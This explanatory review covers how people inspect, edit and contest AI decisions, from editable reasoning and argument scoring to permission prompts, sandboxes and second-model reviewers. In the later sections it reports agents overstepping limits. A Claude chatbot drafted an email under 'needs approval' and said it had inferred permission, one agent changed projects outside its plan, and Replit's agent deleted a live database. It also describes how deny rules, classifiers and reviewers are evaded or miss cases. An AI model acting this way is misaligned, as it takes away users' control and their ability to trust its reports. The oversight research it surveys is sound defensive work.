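One dispute in the log shows how the editing works. A first-year conservatory student wanted a piano phrase that was "gentle but slightly unstable, like breathing". The version with hidden reasoning gave her broken chords in C major. She tried "fragile" and then "wavering" and got the same safe chords. Mutelier displayed its interpretation of "gentle" as a slow tempo and "unstable" as a suspension that resolves. A suspension is a note held from one chord into the next, where it clashes until it resolves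 by moving to a note that fits. The student objected that the suspension should stay unresolved, deleted the resolution step and added the comment "leave second unresolved". (A second is the interval between two neighbouring notes.) The next version of the phrase kept the clash.

The system had partly followed her description, since a suspension does sound unstable, but it then added a conventional step that undid the effect. Rephrasing the prompt was a poor way to correct that step, because her description of the mood had not been the problem.

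A songwriter's experience shows the difference between seeing a step and being able to change it. He asked for a rhythm in 7/8, an uneven metre, but the tool kept changing it to ordinary 4/4. When the tool showed its reasoning, he could read the step that "normalised" the rhythm but could not stop it, and the music drifted further from his idea. In Mutelier, he replaced the step with "keep 7/8 pulse", and the next version stayed in 7/8. Flagging a step that had softened a harsh chord also helped a music teacher realise that the original request had been vague, and the teacher rewrote it.

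Average ratings on all three groups of statements were highest for Mutelier, followed by visible reasoning and then hidden reasoning. The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The musicians rated their own experience, and no independent listener judged whether the music had come closer to what the musicians wanted. Hu and colleagues present the averages as charts and report no statistical tests on them.

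Several of the statements also describe the feature under test. One reads "I could challenge specific steps of the system's reasoning", and another is about being able to do more than retry prompts. People using the hidden version had no steps to challenge, so a low score from them shows only that they noticed this. The comparison between the other two versions is fairer, but Mutelier also had the drift warnings and the branches, so any difference can't be attributed to editing alone. Hu and colleagues could have used the logs to measure how often an edit changed the next piece of music, but they use them to illustrate individual disputes and give no overall rate.

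That rate matters because edits did not always work. A professional musician with over twenty years' experience asked for a phrase in the style of Cantonese opera, with open fifths (bare two-note chords) and sliding ornaments. The system kept turning the fifths into three-note chords. The musician deleted that step in Mutelier and wrote that the fifths and slides should stay, but the next version only partly reflected these edits. The musician still valued being able to correct the reasoning directly.

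However, users can contest a step only if editing it has a real chance of changing the result, and an edited step may be just more text in the model's input. If so, the model may ignore it, as Yan's coding agents sometimes ignored soft instructions. The most experienced musicians rated Mutelier lower than the others did. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts had less to gain because existing tools already suit them better. Experts may also have heard more of what the system still got wrong.

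### Editing a spreadsheet agent's decisions

Spreadsheets allow a stricter test than melodies, because a formula can be incorrect. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first gave eight people a simple prototype that paused at each step and accepted corrections in plain language. All eight found the corrections useful, but five hesitated to make them because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps, and they had no way to undo it or compare alternatives.

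The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that runs inside Microsoft Excel and treats a task as a series of open decisions:

1. Before it starts, PISTA shows its plan and a list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to handle missing values. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite them.
2. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It bundles the smaller operations into the same step.
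3. At each pause it shows the formula it used, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills, with a short explanation.
4. The user can ask about that step or edit it alone. If later steps depend on the edit, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can switch between the two and compare.

The first step lists assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, so a person can strike them out before they have any effect. The pauses cover the choices that come up later.

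Any such design has to settle how big each part should be, and PISTA also offers an answer to this. People in the first study found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. Sabouri and colleagues propose showing the operation behind a change instead of everything it affected. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user should judge the formula once instead of looking at 500 highlighted cells. For the museum tickets, a sensible unit would be "bought from a reseller", which covers a dozen clicks.

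Sixteen people then tried PISTA, most of them graduate students and the rest financial analysts. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down agent that edited the spreadsheet directly and summarised its changes. Each task had five scored parts, such as calculating order prices from a separate price sheet or removing duplicate entries.

| Average result | PISTA | Stripped-down agent |
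|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Statistical tests support the last two differences. People also sent fewer prompts with PISTA, though Sabouri and colleagues give its average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, compared with 4.00 for the stripped-down agent. Editing a single step let people write shorter prompts. With the stripped-down agent, one participant had to restate the whole pricing rule, including which sheet held the prices and what to do with blank items. The same person asked PISTA to apply the formula to orders 1 to 7.

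People did not complete noticeably more of the task with PISTA, and they left nearly half of it undone with either agent. They could explain more of what the agent had done when using PISTA, but PISTA had just described each step to them, so some of them may have been repeating its descriptions. The stripped-down agent had none of PISTA's features, so the study cannot separate the benefit of editing the agent's work from the benefit of seeing it. Fifteen of the sixteen participants used the branches, and nine used the editable list of decisions. Several said the list had alerted them to discrepancies they would have missed. But one participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check it thoroughly.

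Sabouri and colleagues noticed that even after people had found the faulty step, many struggled to say what they wanted instead. PISTA suggests possible edits, but static suggestions are of little use to someone who has not yet worked out their goal.

### Correcting what a system believes about its user

Some bad choices come from false information about the user. Suppose the museum agent has wrongly recorded that the family lives out of state. It will choose the non-resident price at every museum, and the parent can correct each purchase without fixing the record. Some interfaces therefore let users edit the information the system holds about them.

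*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) describes Tempo, a system that lets users correct ambitious inferences about themselves part by part. Tempo uses screenshots of a person's everyday computer use to describe what they are doing at four levels. Operations, such as a click, make up actions. Actions make up activities, and activities serve "strivings", the long-term goals that the system infers the person is pursuing. Users can rewrite, move, merge or remove entries.

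One of the researchers found that Tempo had filed ordinary administrative messages, about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper, under community engagement and treated them as evidence of a wish for professional visibility. When the researcher removed the community engagement activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the inferred goals into one. The researcher corrected the mistake with a single edit to the activity, without searching through hundreds of screenshots.

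Tempo marks every entry the user has edited, and its code blocks any later update that would rename, merge or delete that entry. This makes the user's wording safer than in Mutelier, where the model could partly ignore what the musician had written. But the code protects only the stored entry. Tempo passes the user's corrections to the model as constraints on new inferences, and their effect there still depends on the model applying them sensibly.

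Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week and then edited its conclusions in a lab session. They also used a plainer view that showed inferred goals next to the raw screenshots. Thirteen found Tempo's layered view transparent enough, compared with six for the plain view. All fourteen found the layered view's evidence useful, compared with ten for the plain view. In the plain view, people could tell that a goal was wrong but often not where the system had made the mistake. One said, "I don't know how to edit the goal based on what you've captured."

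The two views contained goals from different versions of the system, so differences between the goals may explain part of the gap. Two people preferred the plain view, one because it was simpler and the other because its longer list of goals seemed more complete. The study had only one editing session, so it could not test whether corrections improve later inferences, which is the main reason to make them.

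People were also not always reliable judges of their own goals. One participant could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but did not know the right one and wanted several options to choose from, a difficulty similar to one PISTA's users had with spreadsheets. Several other participants in the study accepted a description without checking the evidence because they found it validating, so an editable profile protects people only from mistakes they are inclined to dispute.

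*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) shows that much of an agent can stay out of its user's reach even when its answer looks open to inspection. Ouilhet Olmos built Alicia, a personal agent that answers from an archive of notes. Alicia once answered that courage requires vulnerability and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Alicia had not retrieved that note for the answer, and the note had no passage about courage. The claim came from a summary that Alicia had written earlier, which the answer didn't mention. A user who objected to the cited note would have left the summary unchanged, and Alicia could have repeated the claim.

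A reviewer then went through 33 of the agent's citations and judged that an unmentioned intermediate document had supplied the whole claim in 16 cases and part of it in 4. Ouilhet Olmos also listed what an ordinary user, without access to the files and code, could challenge. Only one control clearly qualified, the confirmation before Alicia sends an email. This is a single agent built and used by one person, so the figures can't be generalized to other products. But they show why an editable output has to include the intermediate documents that supplied its claims, since a person could otherwise edit every visible part of an answer and still miss them.

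### Arguments that carry scores

In Mutelier and PISTA, a language model works out what follows from an edit. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, replaces some of that guesswork with calculation. It represents information as arguments that support or attack one another and uses fixed rules to decide which conclusions to accept.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, begin with what a person might be objecting to. It could be a single output, the reasoning that led to that output, or the model as a whole. They illustrate this with a lender that follows three rules:

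- An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
- A continuously employed applicant gets the loan.
- Anyone else is refused.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who took parental leave. She can object without knowing the reason, but she has little to argue with. If the lender tells her that career breaks counted against her, she can explain her break. If it shows her the rules, she can object that the definition of continuous employment penalises parents. A regulator who reads the same rules can make that objection on behalf of every applicant.

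Leofante and colleagues conclude that a contestable system needs four things: explanations, a way for the challenger to state grounds, a way for the two sides to interact, and a method of redress that changes the system when an objection succeeds. In this case, redress could add an exception for parental leave to the first rule. They say argumentation can serve all four, because the arguments explain the result and give people something to attack.

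DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") is one widely used way to do the arithmetic. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone supports or attacks it. The method first combines all the supporters of an argument into one number, and does the same for its attackers:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

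Here s₁ to sₙ are the strengths of the individual supporters or attackers. A single argument keeps its own strength, and an empty side counts as 0. The method then compares the two sides. If support is at least as strong as attack, the score rises towards 1:

final score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

If attack is stronger, the score falls towards 0:

final score = base − base × (attack − support)

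When the two sides are equal, the base score does not change. The calculation starts with arguments that nothing supports or attacks and works up to the main claim.

Suppose the museum agent uses this method to decide whether to book Saturday, and it books any day that scores above 0.5. The claim "Saturday is the best day" starts at 0.5. It is supported by the argument that the family's calendar is empty on Saturday (0.8) and attacked by the argument that Saturday is the most crowded day (0.6). Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent books Saturday.

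The parent objects to the first argument, pointing out that the calendar is empty only because nobody entered the children's football match. This objection has a strength of 0.7 and lowers the supporting argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The attack on the claim is now stronger than the support by 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, so the claim drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.32, and the agent has to consider another day. The parent changed the conclusion by correcting one premise, without having to argue about Saturday itself or repeat the rest of the request, and anyone can check the size of the change.

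Freedman and colleagues (2024) connected this approach to language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Decision-Making*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives them base scores, then a formal method such as DF-QuAD computes the verdict. A person who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the method recalculates the verdict. In Mutelier, by contrast, the model was free to follow only part of the musician's edit.

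Whoever sets the scores still has most of the power over the outcome. If the system had scored the parent's objection at 0.2 instead of 0.7, the supporting argument would have fallen only to 0.64, the claim would have scored 0.52, and the agent would have booked Saturday anyway. In this example, an objection overturns the choice only if it scores above 0.25, so the parent would be looking at a precise calculation whose outcome depended on one number that a model had made up.

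Letting the user set the score works for a personal agent, since the parent should decide how the family spends its weekend. It cannot work for a lender, because every refused applicant would give their own objection a score of 1. Someone other than the applicant has to judge how strong the objection is, and the applicant needs evidence to persuade that person.

A weakness of the combining rule is that it treats arguments as independent. Three supporting arguments with a strength of 0.5 each give a combined strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, even if they make the same point in different words. A language model can easily produce such near-copies, so a person may defeat one version of an argument while two others still support the claim.

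Contestability also depends on whether the arguments are the real basis of the decision. In Freedman and colleagues' design, the verdict comes from the graph of arguments, so changing the graph changes the verdict if the score moves far enough. How the language model arrived at the arguments and their base scores remains hidden. Researchers also use argument graphs to describe models that make decisions by other means, such as neural networks. Leofante and colleagues say that explanations for contestation should be faithful, and the difficulties with displayed reasoning apply here too. If the graph only approximates the model, an applicant may defeat an argument that the model never used. The score on the screen changes, but the lender's model keeps refusing people with career breaks until someone changes the model.

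## The case for asking less and setting limits in advance

People delegate jobs like buying tickets to save themselves work, but a parent who can inspect and edit every step of the purchase also has to read every step. Supporters of asking less argue that each prompt uses some of a person's limited attention, and that after enough prompts people approve without reading. The prompts then protect nobody, although every action is recorded as approved. They conclude that a system should interrupt people rarely, for decisions that matter, and leave the rest to limits that people set once in advance and software always enforces.

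### When a question is worth asking

The calculation behind this position predates language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz took up the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and worked out when an automated assistant should act, ask or do nothing. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook. It read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

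Call that probability p. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if the user doesn't:

expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that helping is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.5 if the user wants help and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because the question is a small nuisance. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of helping is p and that of doing nothing is 1 − 0.5p. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and help if it is higher.

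Questions are more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else. If asking is worth only 0.7, it is the best option only between 0.6 and 0.7, and if it is worth only 0.65, it is never the best option.

Horvitz also let users set the two thresholds. He recommended that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the relevant week and left the choice to the user. A museum agent could likewise show the free slots for the whole weekend without selecting a day.

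For an agent's silent assumptions, the calculation reduces to a simple rule. The agent should ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

Suppose an agent makes forty assumptions, and each has a 2% chance of wasting ten minutes of the user's time. The expected loss from each is 0.2 minutes, so if a question takes half a minute to answer, none of the forty is worth asking about. Over the whole task, the user would spend 20 minutes answering questions to avoid an expected loss of 8 minutes.

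The user still faces an expected loss of eight minutes, however, and doesn't know it. If the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one assumption is wrong. Under the rule, the agent can only ask or stay silent, but there are quicker ways to inform people than asking. A list of all forty assumptions that takes two minutes to skim, and lets the user catch half the errors, would cut the expected loss by four minutes. The rule also relies on the agent's own estimate of the chance of error, and the museum agent may have had no doubts about Saturday.

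Permission rules have a similar gap, because a rule that allows any purchase under 20 dollars also allows fifty of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on the combined effect of allowed actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most requests are harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of requests, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*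 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

A test with dangerous requests is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. The decline during sessions fits the fatigue explanation, although the testers who clicked through the most prompts may have been less careful from the start.

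Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, including actual damage and security flaws. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

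Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts, but public reports can't establish each person's motive. They also found that the model's own mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and failures in the software around it were a factor in 218, so more attentive users would not have prevented all the damage.

Developers also describe the habit themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People probably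 overstate their care in such surveys.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed systems learn from past answers which actions no longer need a prompt. If the user was tired or facing a deadline when approving those actions, the system learns a permission that the user never deliberately chose.

### Sandboxes and standing rules

If approval prompts fail because there are too many, one remedy is to make some actions impossible, so that nobody has to judge them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let people configure what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 accepted rules written in advance.

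Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which shell commands, and any programs they start, can write only in the current working folder. The operating system enforces this limit, and a separate program restricts network traffic to approved sites. The agent works without prompts inside these limits and asks when it needs to go beyond them. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret files, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

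Codex uses the same approach. By default, it runs with network access off and in a sandbox that usually limits it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Sandboxes often don't fit the work, a problem Zhong and colleagues found in 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked software tests and builds, and the agent then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, people switched the sandbox off. A sandbox also does little to protect the files inside it, which the agent can still delete. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a live database because its settings gave it write access to production data during development.

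Claude Code also lets users and employers set standing rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a deny rule blocks an action even in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, and an ask rule still prompts the user when a second model reviews everything else. People can therefore reserve their attention for a few actions, such as publishing code.

A rule helps only if it covers what the agent actually does. Many products enforce rules by matching the text of a command against a pattern. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent barred from using "rm", the usual command for deleting files, can still delete them through a Python script. They propose that the file system enforce rules on files and folders instead, so that the rules apply to every command that touches them.

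People also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands, and many of these rules let any Python program run. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules within OpenAI. One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no checks.

Other users avoid deciding in advance. Salerno and colleagues note that participants in an experiment by Yan set most of their standing rules to "ask", which brings the prompts back.

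For the museum tickets, a prepaid card would have capped the cost, and a rule to ask before buying from any site except the museum's would have flagged the reseller, but neither would have caught that the tickets were for the wrong day.

### Approving a plan

People may pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, and catching that mismatch is a good reason to show a plan.

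Claude Code's plan mode works in four steps:

1. The agent reads files and explores the project, but it normally can't edit the source code.
2. It writes a plan and presents it to the user.
3. The user approves the plan, edits it directly or sends it back with comments.
4. On approval, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue under automatic review.

Approving a plan doesn't keep the agent within it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed. A plan also can't cover choices that appear only later, such as the seat row.

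### Review by a second model

Automatic review keeps a check on individual actions but gives the job to another model. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic describes how it handles each action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions that the user's narrower allow rules cover. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows all Python programs.
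2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. A second model, the classifier, checks everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again with written reasoning.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user.

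The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from using explanations to influence the classifier's decision, and avoids relying on explanations that may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

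Few people do so. In the study of 1,053 testers, a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It missed only six that a tester had caught. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

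OpenAI's auto-review for Codex checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused only seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In a separate test with artificial cases of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked it into approving commands, and that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

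Automatic review is now common. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Codex still sends requests to the user by default, but people can send them to an automatic reviewer instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this leaves the sandbox unchanged and only changes who considers requests to go beyond it. Anthropic accepts that a model reviewer will always miss some cases, and has put most of its engineering effort into enforced limits on access. Those limits have also produced many of its most surprising security failures.

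Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or instructions explicitly call for them. That may suit a developer who leaves an agent running overnight. But an agent that asks fewer questions is more likely to choose tickets for Saturday without checking, and a reviewer that looks for destructive or unauthorised actions would probably not block them.

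### What the user gives up

All these designs require less attention from users by making them give up something else. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five commercial agents with 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions.

The proposals have three main aims: to ask little of the user, to state rules with formal precision, and to enforce them without depending on a model's judgement. Each aim appears in 11 or 12 proposals, but no proposal fully achieves all three. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write, but a model usually has to interpret them. Formal rules are precise but harder for most people to write. Five proposals avoid both problems by predicting the rules from the user's request or the situation, so the user doesn't have to state them. Only six proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and no proposal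 proves that its enforcement code works correctly. Such proof would be useful because, in Yan's case, deny rules loaded but did not stop the agent.

Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that each lacked some form of user control. Some of the agents may have changed since.

| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Offered "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked" | Prevent it from sometimes approving its own actions under "needs approval" |
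| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files and folders | Withdraw that access within the app once a session had it |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission | Grant approval in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | Worked in a remote browser without permission settings | Set rules for what it did there |
| Codex | Asked the user, with automatic review as an option | Turn on automatic review for some tools only |

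The Claude chatbot is the most worrying example because its setting misrepresented who was deciding. With "needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner argue that a system must show when a model is making permission decisions, and that people need practical ways to control those decisions. They don't want a return to constant approval prompts.

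Zhong and colleagues propose saving users' attention by letting the agent work and holding back its changes for one final review. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. The agent appears to edit and delete files as usual, but the originals stay intact until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state. Users can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before allowing access to sensitive files.

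Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. They remained on hold for the user to reject, but that protection depends on the user reading the final list of changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user.

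A single review also suits the forty assumptions, since the user can look at them together instead of answering forty questions. It works best when nothing irreversible has happened yet. Sending an email or paying for a ticket can't be undone the way a file edit can. So the museum agent could fill the basket, then show the day, seller and total price before it pays.

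## The case that challenge needs evidence and an independent reviewer

The parent can still change the day or the seller before the agent pays, but a visitor refused a discount by the museum's automated check can't edit the result, and neither can someone refused a loan by a bank's model. A "challenge this decision" button in the bank's refusal letter would achieve little by itself. The applicant may not know what the bank got wrong, the bank may be free to ignore her complaint, and the person who reads it may work for the team that built the model. Supporters of this position conclude that people subject to these decisions need grounds for challenge that the decision maker has to accept, and an impartial reviewer with the power to act on them.

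### Holding a decision maker to its own standard

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for such grounds in the decision maker's own rules. A bank that aims to lend to people who will repay can hardly defend refusing someone who will. They distinguish three decisions about the same person:

- **The correct decision.** Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank should lend exactly when y = 1, but nobody can observe y at the time.
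- **The decision her true features warrant.** Features are the facts the bank uses, such as income and debts. Let x be their true values and p(x) the real probability that someone with those values repays. The bank chooses a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) and should lend if p(x) > τ.
- **The actual decision.** The bank has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and a stored file, x̃, which may contain errors. It lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

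A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the correct decision. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that the true features warrant. Despite its name, the normative test checks only whether the decision fits the bank's aims, not whether those aims are good.

Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.8. An applicant earns 3,400 euros a month, but her file still lists the 2,400 she earned in an earlier job. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.74, so the bank refuses. With the right income, the estimate would be 0.86 and the bank would lend. If the model is reliable, the refusal is epistemically contestable. The applicant doesn't have to show that the model is bad or that the threshold is too strict. She needs a payslip and a rerun of the model, and the bank could object only by questioning the model it relies on. But the refusal would stand if the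 corrected estimate were still below the threshold, at 0.78 for example.

The two tests can disagree. Among applicants with a true probability of repaying of 0.86, about 14 in 100 fail to repay. If she were one of them, the refusal would have been epistemically contestable even though it was normatively correct. Conversely, if 100 applicants each have a true probability of 0.74, the bank refuses them all, although about 74 would have repaid. Those 74 refusals are normatively contestable, but nobody can tell which ones they are when the bank decides. By choosing a threshold of 0.8, the bank accepts these mistakes in advance, and applicants can't use either test to argue that the threshold is too high.

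### Why explanations are weak grounds for reversal

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model's output would help people challenge it. The usual argument is that if the explanation of a loan decision conflicts with what people know about lending, the model has probably made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three popular explanation methods, such a conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere among inputs close to the applicant's.

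In one of their examples, a model trained on a public data set of 1,000 German borrowers refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. The request for 1,382 is a counterfactual explanation, a slightly different set of facts that would have produced the other decision. Two requests only 38 apart should normally get the same answer, so one decision is probably wrong. It may be the refusal, but it may also be the approval at 1,382, in which case the applicant has found an error that gives them no claim to a loan.

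The other two methods have the same weakness. LIME estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score by fitting a linear model to the scores of similar applications. Anchors searches for a few features that are almost always enough to produce the decision.

| Method | Common-sense rule it may conflict with | What a conflict can show |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar applicants should get the same decision | The model decides wrongly about this applicant or a similar one |
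| LIME | Asking for a larger loan should not raise the chance of approval | The model's probability is wrong for this applicant or a similar one |
| Anchors | Certain facts should be enough for the opposite decision | The model decides wrongly about this applicant or a similar one |

LIME gives the weakest grounds for a challenge, because a wrong probability doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In one constructed example, the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 across a group of similar applicants, while the model's estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The model has the trend backwards, but with a threshold of 0.5 its decisions are still correct for everyone in the group.

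All of this relies on the common-sense rule, which is often wrong. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, even if they are otherwise identical.

The model in the German example was also unusually poor. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let it overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of its training data. It classified 68% of the test borrowers correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. Better models should produce fewer such oddities, but the logical point would still hold for any they produced.

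### Three kinds of evidence that justify reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision.

**Wrong input data** is the evidence in the loan example. To find it, the applicant must be able to see her file. To tell whether the wrong income affected the decision, she also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of other inputs.

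**Conflicting models that are equally good.** Anyone who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever decision her features warrant, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. If the bank picked its model at random, it therefore ran at least a 40% risk of deciding wrongly about her:

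chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

The bank must choose the 100 models without using her file, because otherwise it could pick models that agree with its decision. The calculation also assumes that the file is accurate.

This is weaker evidence than a corrected income. A 60–40 split shows that the refusal was partly luck, but most of the models would still refuse her. The formula can also understate a strong case. If 95 of the 100 equally good models would approve her and the bank happened to use one of the other five, the formula gives a minimum risk of only 5%. An applicant would learn more from the split than from the formula.

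Suppose a school's model flags a student for cheating after examining only the submitted answers, but the student also has handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. The flag may be reasonable given the answers alone and still be wrong because the model neglected overruling facts in the other material. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision maker who uses extra facts perfectly makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores them.

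Real decision makers can't use such facts perfectly, because a model has no input for a handwritten draft. The model can use the applicant's corrected income to produce a new score of 0.86, but it may have no way to score a signed contract for a better job starting next month. A person then has to judge how much the contract matters.

Providing all this evidence would be expensive. The bank would have to train extra models, answer submissions and perhaps expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate the decision at all if it can't support challenges. They say European data protection law arguably already gives people a right to this evidence.

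Freiesleben and colleagues' account works best when both sides want the same result. For example, a loan applicant who will repay and a bank that wants repayment both gain from correcting the applicant's file. When interests conflict, they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate.

### Enough to start a review and enough to overturn

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, expect the two sides of a challenge to be adversaries, since an institution that admits an error may lose trust or face liability. They distinguish evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review (the triggering standard), from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They define contestability by the lower, triggering standard.

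In the loan example, the payslip should trigger a review, and the new score of 0.86 should overturn the refusal. The applicant has the payslip, but only the bank can produce the score. If the bank demanded proof of a different result before opening a review, it could block every challenge, including justified ones.

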